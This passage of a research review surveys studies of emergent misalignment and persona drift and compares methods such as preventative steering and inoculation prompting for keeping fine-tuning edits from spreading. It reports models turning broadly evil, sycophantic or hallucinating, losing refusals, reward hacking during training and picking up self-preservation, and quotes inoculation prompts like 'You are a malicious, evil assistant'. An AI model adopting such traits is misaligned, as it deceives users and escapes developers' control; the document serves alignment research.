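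Loosening can't be the whole explanation, because models with no assistant character can also become misaligned. Betley and colleagues trained a base version of Qwen on insecure code. Because the model answered everything with code, they embedded their questions in the code of a web app. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate, while a base model trained on secure code did not. The exact rates are uncertain because some answers were both insecure code and hostile messages. Wang and colleagues also found misalignment in a version of GPT-4o without safety training.

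Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, scored misaligned models and their base versions on hundreds of questions. The scores usually differed, and the average correlation was only about 0.30, so the base model's scores accounted for roughly 9% of the variation. This suggests that the misaligned models had not simply reverted to their base versions, since both should then give harmful answers to the same questions.

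The same study shows that drift still contributes to broad misalignment. The team trained models on human-written chemistry answers from Stack Exchange, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more. The misalignment common to both sets looks like drift, while the extra misalignment from the downvoted set reflects the lower quality of its answers.

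Stories about evil AI don't seem to be essential either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the material about AI in four models' pretraining data, which affected how well they behaved at first. But all four became misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Correlations in the training text could still explain this result, since the text presumably still included human villains.

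Shared dimensions help explain why the change is so broad. According to earlier research summarised by Zhang and colleagues, a model learns general misalignment more easily than it learns to misbehave only in the trained task. Strengthening an existing feature may take less training than learning a new rule about when to behave badly. But a character's position on the Assistant axis isn't enough to predict what it will do. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, yet a model that has just played the demon gives more harmful answers.

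On balance, persona selection explains the controls best, and it can be combined with the other explanations. In the combined account, the characters come from the training text, shared features represent them inside the model, and loosening adds a general drift. The main weakness of persona selection is that, after almost any result, one can think of a character who would behave that way. Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about a model's character as one would about a person's, but forecasts from human psychology were only modestly accurate in the 24-trait experiment. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour persona selection covers.

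### Trait directions that change with the persona

Several experiments suggest that the effect of a direction associated with a trait depends partly on which character the model is playing. Editing would be simplest if each trait had a fixed direction that always had the same effect. Spillover would then come from slightly misaligned directions, which a developer could correct one at a time.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that trait directions changed when the model was prompted with different personas. These changes were consistent across traits and matched differences in how the model behaved under steering. Detectors built from the directions also varied in how well they worked.

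Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied preferences instead of traits. They had Gemma 3 27B choose between two tasks at a time, calculated how strongly it preferred each of 6,000 tasks, and used regression to find a direction in its activations that predicted those preferences. Along this direction, harmful tasks scored 4.5 points lower than similar harmless ones when the model was the default Assistant, and 1.2 points higher when it played an evil character.

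So the direction seems to represent whatever the current character likes, rather than what is good or harmless. Steering along it changed which task the model chose under all six prompted personas, from about 5% to 95% on average. In open-ended answers, the same steering appeared to make the evil character more evil and a contrarian character more contrarian, but it didn't make the Assistant measurably more evil. A developer who had tested the steering only on the Assistant could not have predicted its effect on the other characters.

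All the personas appear to share some machinery. A direction learned from one persona's choices predicted another's choices with an average correlation of about 0.44. The directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09, but Gilg and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the personas use different features, because regression can find quite different directions that pick up the same information.

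The sharing may not extend to personas that come from training. After Qwen 3.5 122B was fine-tuned into a sadistic character, the default Assistant's preference direction had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's direction had a correlation of 0.05 with the Assistant's. This could mean that training builds new preferences that prompting doesn't. But the successful transfers between prompted personas were on Gemma, so the difference between models may explain the result instead. Directions did transfer to trained characters on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

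Even the representation of facts can change during role-play. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed a conversation in which the model comes to describe itself as a god. A direction that separated true answers from false ones still worked for general questions, but it reversed for questions about the subject of the conversation, so true answers registered as false.

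These results are a problem for any attempt to correct spillover one trait at a time. Suppose the direction for honesty is (1, 0) in the default Assistant, and a warmth edit changes the character so that the direction becomes (0.6, 0.8). A push of 5 along the old direction now moves the model only 3 units toward honesty, and another 4 units in a direction unrelated to honesty. The same honesty edit is now weaker and has a side effect.

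This may be one reason why the effect of combined edits often differs from the sum of their separate effects. It also limits how far a developer can rely on measurements of single edits. Spillover measured on the default Assistant describes that character, and a large edit may produce a different character.

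## Methods for keeping an edit to its target

Suppose a company fine-tunes its assistant on customer-service transcripts to make it more patient, but the staff in those transcripts also flatter customers. Ordinary training teaches the assistant both patience and flattery. The company could rewrite the data, much as one teacher model wrote both answers in each preference pair in *Persona Cartography*. It could also keep the transcripts and change the training so the assistant learns less of the flattery.

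### Preventative steering

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* introduced preventative steering, which adds the direction for an unwanted trait, such as flattery, to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. This can keep the model from learning the trait because training mainly changes whatever prevents the model from matching its training answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's activations start at 1 along the flattery direction and the training answers fit a value of 4. Ordinary training changes the weights until they supply the missing 3. If steering already supplies 3, training doesn't need to change the weights, and the value returns to 1 when steering stops. If steering supplies 5, the value starts at 6 and training lowers it by 2, so the model ends at −1 without steering, less flattering than it was originally.

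Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found a similar reversal when they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on malicious answers. Training pushed the activations further along the "evil" direction, but pushed them back when the steering vector was added. The model's evil score after training was 92 out of 100 without steering and 33 with it. A model that was already evil also scored 61 points lower after further training on malicious answers with steering than without it.

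A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, so the vector has to represent the right trait. The reversed push explains only part of the protection. When the researchers removed that part of the training signal, the protection weakened but didn't disappear.

The usual alternative is to train normally and subtract the trait direction whenever the model runs. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two methods by teaching Qwen 2.5 7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Learning new facts can make a model hallucinate more, because stating a new fact and hallucinating both involve asserting something its earlier training didn't support. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model got 93% of the new facts right. With enough steering to return hallucination to its original level, it got 79% right under preventative steering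 and 37% under subtraction. Subtraction also lowered its MMLU scores, while preventative steering preserved them.

Chen and Arditi also tested preventative steering on training data that doesn't cause the traits it is meant to prevent. Training on medical answers with mistakes gives the model undesirable traits, but training on correct ones doesn't make it evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate. Steering during training on the correct answers hardly affected MMLU, but it reduced sycophancy and hallucination from their usual levels to about zero. This looks like the overshoot in the flattery example. The reduction may be welcome, but nothing in the training data required it.

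### An audit of refusals

MMLU scores can't reveal a change in refusals, so Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested for one directly in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026). They fine-tuned three models on data that displays either hallucination or sycophancy, and steered against that trait at strengths from 0 to 3. Without steering, trait scores were between 89 and 100. The models stayed coherent at every strength, and their MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points across strengths. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

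| Trait steered against | Model | Trait score at strength 3 | Unsafe answers, no steering | Unsafe answers, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 61 | 22 |
| Hallucination | Qwen 2.5 7B | 77 | 72 | 4 |
| Hallucination | Qwen 2.5 14B | 70 | 91 | 6 |
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 28 | 8 | 12 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 2.5 7B | 60 | 20 | 14 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 2.5 14B | 76 | 48 | 48 |

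Steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than hallucination. Unsafe answers fell mostly at steering strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination scores were still above 96.

The training data probably explains part of this. Without steering, models trained on the hallucination data gave many more unsafe answers than models trained on the sycophancy data, so the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal by itself. The steering may mostly have prevented that damage. Tang and colleagues didn't run the safety tests on the original models, so their results can't show whether steering preserved the original refusals or added new ones. They also didn't test whether the steered models refused harmless requests more often.

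The safety tests also gave conflicting results. At steering strengths where the two Qwen models gave almost no unsafe answers on HarmBench, they still complied with roughly 25 to 43% of the unsafe requests on XSTest. Steering the larger Qwen model against sycophancy left its HarmBench result unchanged, improved its score on a third test from 67 to 61 (lower is better), and raised unsafe compliance on XSTest from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be chance.

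In the audit, steering at one layer barely reduced hallucination itself, though the same strength had been enough for Chen and Arditi, who steered at every layer. Data full of deliberate hallucinations is probably also harder to counteract than a list of true facts.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting needs only text, whereas preventative steering requires access to a model's activations. The company adds an instruction such as "Flatter the customer" to every training prompt, then leaves it out when the assistant is in use. The instruction already accounts for the flattery in the transcripts, so the assistant learns to flatter on request rather than in general. The same effect protected GPT-4o from broad misalignment when users had asked for the insecure code.

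Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the method in *Inoculation Prompting* by training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" during training, it answered later questions in English but still often used capitals. When they added an instruction to capitalise instead, it learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

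The same researchers used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The prompt greatly reduced the broad misalignment in each case, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. One dataset contained only eccentric tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

A prompt's effect depends on its meaning. A prompt that mentioned writing code but not errors gave no protection against insecure code. In another experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B first learned that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish, even though it doesn't mention the language. An equivalent prompt for Alice, who wrote in capitals, was less effective.

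Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on sycophancy in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained Gemma 2B on conversations in which a user proposes a correct answer to a mathematics problem and the model praises and confirms it. Because the user was always right in this data, the model also learned to confirm wrong answers. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training reduced this sycophancy, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

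Inoculation prompts that asked for praise reduced praise but mostly didn't reduce agreement with wrong answers. This fits the evidence from activation steering that praise and agreement with wrong answers are separate behaviours. A developer who describes the problem only as "sycophancy" may therefore inoculate against the wrong part of it.

Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing a prompt by how strongly it produces the unwanted behaviour before training. In four cases, that strength predicted the prompt's effectiveness, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. The method failed for a base model that didn't follow the instructions.

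Inoculation prompting and preventative steering can also block wanted traits. Grant and colleagues trained Qwen on malicious answers written in capitals, treating the capitals as a harmless habit to keep. Ordinary training produced 99% capitals. At settings that cut the evil score from 92 to between 31 and 38, capitals fell to 55% with inoculation prompting and 51% with preventative steering. Stronger settings removed nearly all the evil but also stopped the model from learning to use capitals. The team trained on the prompts as well as the answers, which made inoculation suppress the capitals more than it otherwise would have.

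### Traits that return under another prompt

Inoculation ties a trait to a request, so the trait can come back when a later prompt resembles that request. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt still gave misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, found that the trait can also come back under a prompt that shares the inoculation prompt's structure or keywords, or even one that negates it. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when asked to. A company that tests its assistant only under the default prompt could miss these failures.

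*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mixes the model's reports about itself into the training data, which reduced misalignment under prompts similar to the inoculation prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculation prompt only to training examples that may contain the unwanted trait.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to an earlier stage of training. In one comparison, this reduced misaligned answers from 41% to 17% on questions outside the subject of the later fine-tuning. Inoculation prompting did about as well on those questions and better on questions within the subject.

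Despite these weaknesses, companies already use inoculation prompting in deployed systems. Riché and colleagues cite a 75 to 90% reduction in the misalignment caused by reward hacking (cheating on the tests that determine a model's reward) during production training.

### Inoculation adapters and concept ablation

Some unwanted traits are hard to produce with a prompt. A safety-trained model may refuse to write hate speech even when prompted to during training, and a prompt can't give a model an ability it doesn't yet have. Riché and colleagues therefore replace the prompt with an adapter. They train one adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone, freeze it, and attach it while training a second adapter on the real training data. Afterward, they keep only the second adapter.

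In one test, the training answers were in French but encoded with a cipher. The researchers wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher, which no prompt could make it use. With inoculation adapters, the model learned to speak some French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training data contained no unencoded French. Inoculation prompting didn't prevent it from learning the cipher.

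Concept ablation fine-tuning also works on the model's internals, but it removes the unwanted concept during training instead of supplying it. At chosen layers, it deletes the part of each activation that lies along that concept's directions, as one of the methods in *SteeringSafety* did in already trained models. Later layers never receive the deleted part, so a weight change that adds more of it can't bring the model closer to its training answers. The weights have to change in some other way to match those answers.

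*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a roughly tenfold reduction in emergent misalignment from concept ablation on two models. Before using this method, the developer needs a tool that splits each model's activations into sparse features, and a person has to work out which features represent the unwanted concept.

Riché and colleagues compared all these methods in nine experiments, each with one wanted and one unwanted trait. On average, inoculation adapters offered the best trade-offs, ahead of concept ablation, but the results were too uncertain to say by how much. No method was best at everything. The simplest inoculation adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. More flexible versions kept more of the wanted traits, but they also let through more of the unwanted ones, and more prompts could bring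 those traits back.

A penalty on changes to the model's predictions for neutral text, measured by KL divergence, did worst overall. *SteeringSafety* used the same measure to filter out disruptive edits. The penalty can look good when the developer wants the model to learn only a narrow task, because it limits every kind of generalisation. The company in the opening example wants patience to carry over to new situations, so it needs a method that can distinguish patience from flattery.

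### Steering three attention heads

One way to reduce the side effects of activation steering is to intervene in a smaller part of the model. Researchers usually add a trait direction to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that put personas into that total. In both Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found three attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that contributed strongly to all six personas tested, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones.

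Steering only these heads gave the best balance between trait expression and coherence in 20 of 24 comparisons. For the humorous persona on Qwen, it gave an average trait score of 61 at acceptable coherence, compared with 18 for steering at the usual place. Switching the heads off while a prompt asked for a persona sharply reduced the persona, but coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable.

The experiment also shows why MMLU is a poor check on steering. When Izawa and colleagues steered the residual stream, MMLU scores changed by less than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the written answers had become incoherent.

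Head steering reduces general damage, but that isn't evidence that it reduces spillover between traits. The researchers used the same three heads for every persona, so the choice of heads doesn't separate humour from sycophancy. They tested coherence, knowledge, fluency and instruction-following, but not refusals or traits other than the target. They found that such heads are spread over several layers in larger models, which may make them harder to isolate.

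### Setting several traits at once

A developer who knows which trait tends to move with the target can steer both. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried this mainly on Llama 2 7B Chat. They limited each direction's strength to the range where the trait responds steadily. They then used the directions as coordinate axes and set an activation's position along them, instead of adding a fixed vector.

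For example, the directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0.5, 0.87) are 60° apart, and the activation (2, 0.87) equals 1.5a + 1b. Raising the a coordinate to 3 gives 3a + 1b, or (3.5, 0.87), and leaves the b coordinate at 1. But the activation has moved 1.5 along a, and therefore 0.75 along b. The grid accounts for this overlap but doesn't remove its effect on later layers, so it has the same problem that kept orthogonal directions from stopping spillover.

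For pairs of traits with strongly overlapping directions, such as seeking power and coordinating with other AIs, the method roughly halved the interference. One trait's score varied by 0.83 as the strength of the other changed, compared with 1.51 under ordinary steering. Varying short-sightedness also interfered less with wealth-seeking (0.22, down from 0.57), even though those two directions were already almost orthogonal. Much of the gain must therefore come from setting positions along the directions instead of pushing along them. The grid's main benefit is that the order of the edits no longer matters. Without it, interference was 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the trait set second.

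Warmth and sycophancy proved hard to separate. Steering against sycophancy alone cut the model's preference for warm answers from 61.5% to 26.5%. Adding steering toward warmth raised that preference to 30% with ordinary steering and 43% with the new method, but both methods also raised sycophancy from 46% to 51.5%. The less sycophantic model was still colder than the original. Ogasawara and colleagues suspect this was because their data contained few examples that were warm without being sycophantic.

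Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, reduce overlap between the Big Five directions by learning them one after another. For each trait, they train a classifier to tell high-trait activations from low-trait ones and use its weights as the trait direction. After the first trait, they train each classifier partly on activations shifted by random amounts along the earlier directions. Those shifts don't help distinguish high from low examples of the new trait, so the classifier learns to ignore them.

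A test on Llama 3 8B used the method to raise extraversion and neuroticism and lower agreeableness at the same time. Trait scores run from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is, and a large rise usually means less fluent writing.

| Steering | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Directions learned separately | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 27.2 |
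| Directions learned in sequence | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 14.5 |

The sequence made a large difference, and scores on two ability tests didn't change. But the researchers deliberately moved all three traits, so the result doesn't show that raising extraversion alone would leave neuroticism and agreeableness unchanged. The answers were also self-descriptions of fewer than 15 words, which are little evidence of how the model would give advice or respond to a harmful request.

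### What a developer has to name in advance

Most of these methods work only on traits that the developer has already named. Preventative steering needs a direction for the unwanted trait, inoculation needs a prompt or examples that produce it, and joint steering needs a direction for every trait the developer wants to control. This is a serious limit because spillover is often unexpected. For example, few developers training a model in duty-based ethics, as in the experiment with 24 traits, would have thought to inoculate it against self-preservation.

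A developer can penalize changed predictions, or end training early as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends, without naming a trait. However, neither method lets the developer specify which changes to keep. A more selective approach is to forecast the spillover with a system prompt, as in the 24-trait experiment, and then protect against the unwanted changes it predicts. Those forecasts were only moderately accurate, so the developer would still have to repeat the tests after training.

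| Method | What the developer needs beforehand | What it limited in tests | What these tests left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventative steering | A direction for the unwanted trait | Evil, sycophancy and hallucination, though only partly in the audit | Refusal of harmless requests |
| Inoculation prompting | A prompt that produces the unwanted trait | Broad misalignment, sycophancy, reward hacking, toxicity | Spillover onto the Big Five |
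| Inoculation adapters | Examples of the unwanted trait | The same kinds of trait, plus some that no prompt could produce | Spillover onto the Big Five |
| Concept ablation | Internal features that a person has identified as the unwanted concept | Emergent misalignment | A wide range of model families and sizes |
| Steering three heads | A direction for the target trait, and the location of the heads | Loss of coherence | Refusals and all other traits |
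| Clipped, orthogonal steering | Directions for both traits in a pair | About half the interference within the pair | Refusals and traits outside the pair |
| Personality sliders | Labelled examples for every trait to be controlled | Interference among three steered traits, loss of fluency | Refusals, and advice to users |
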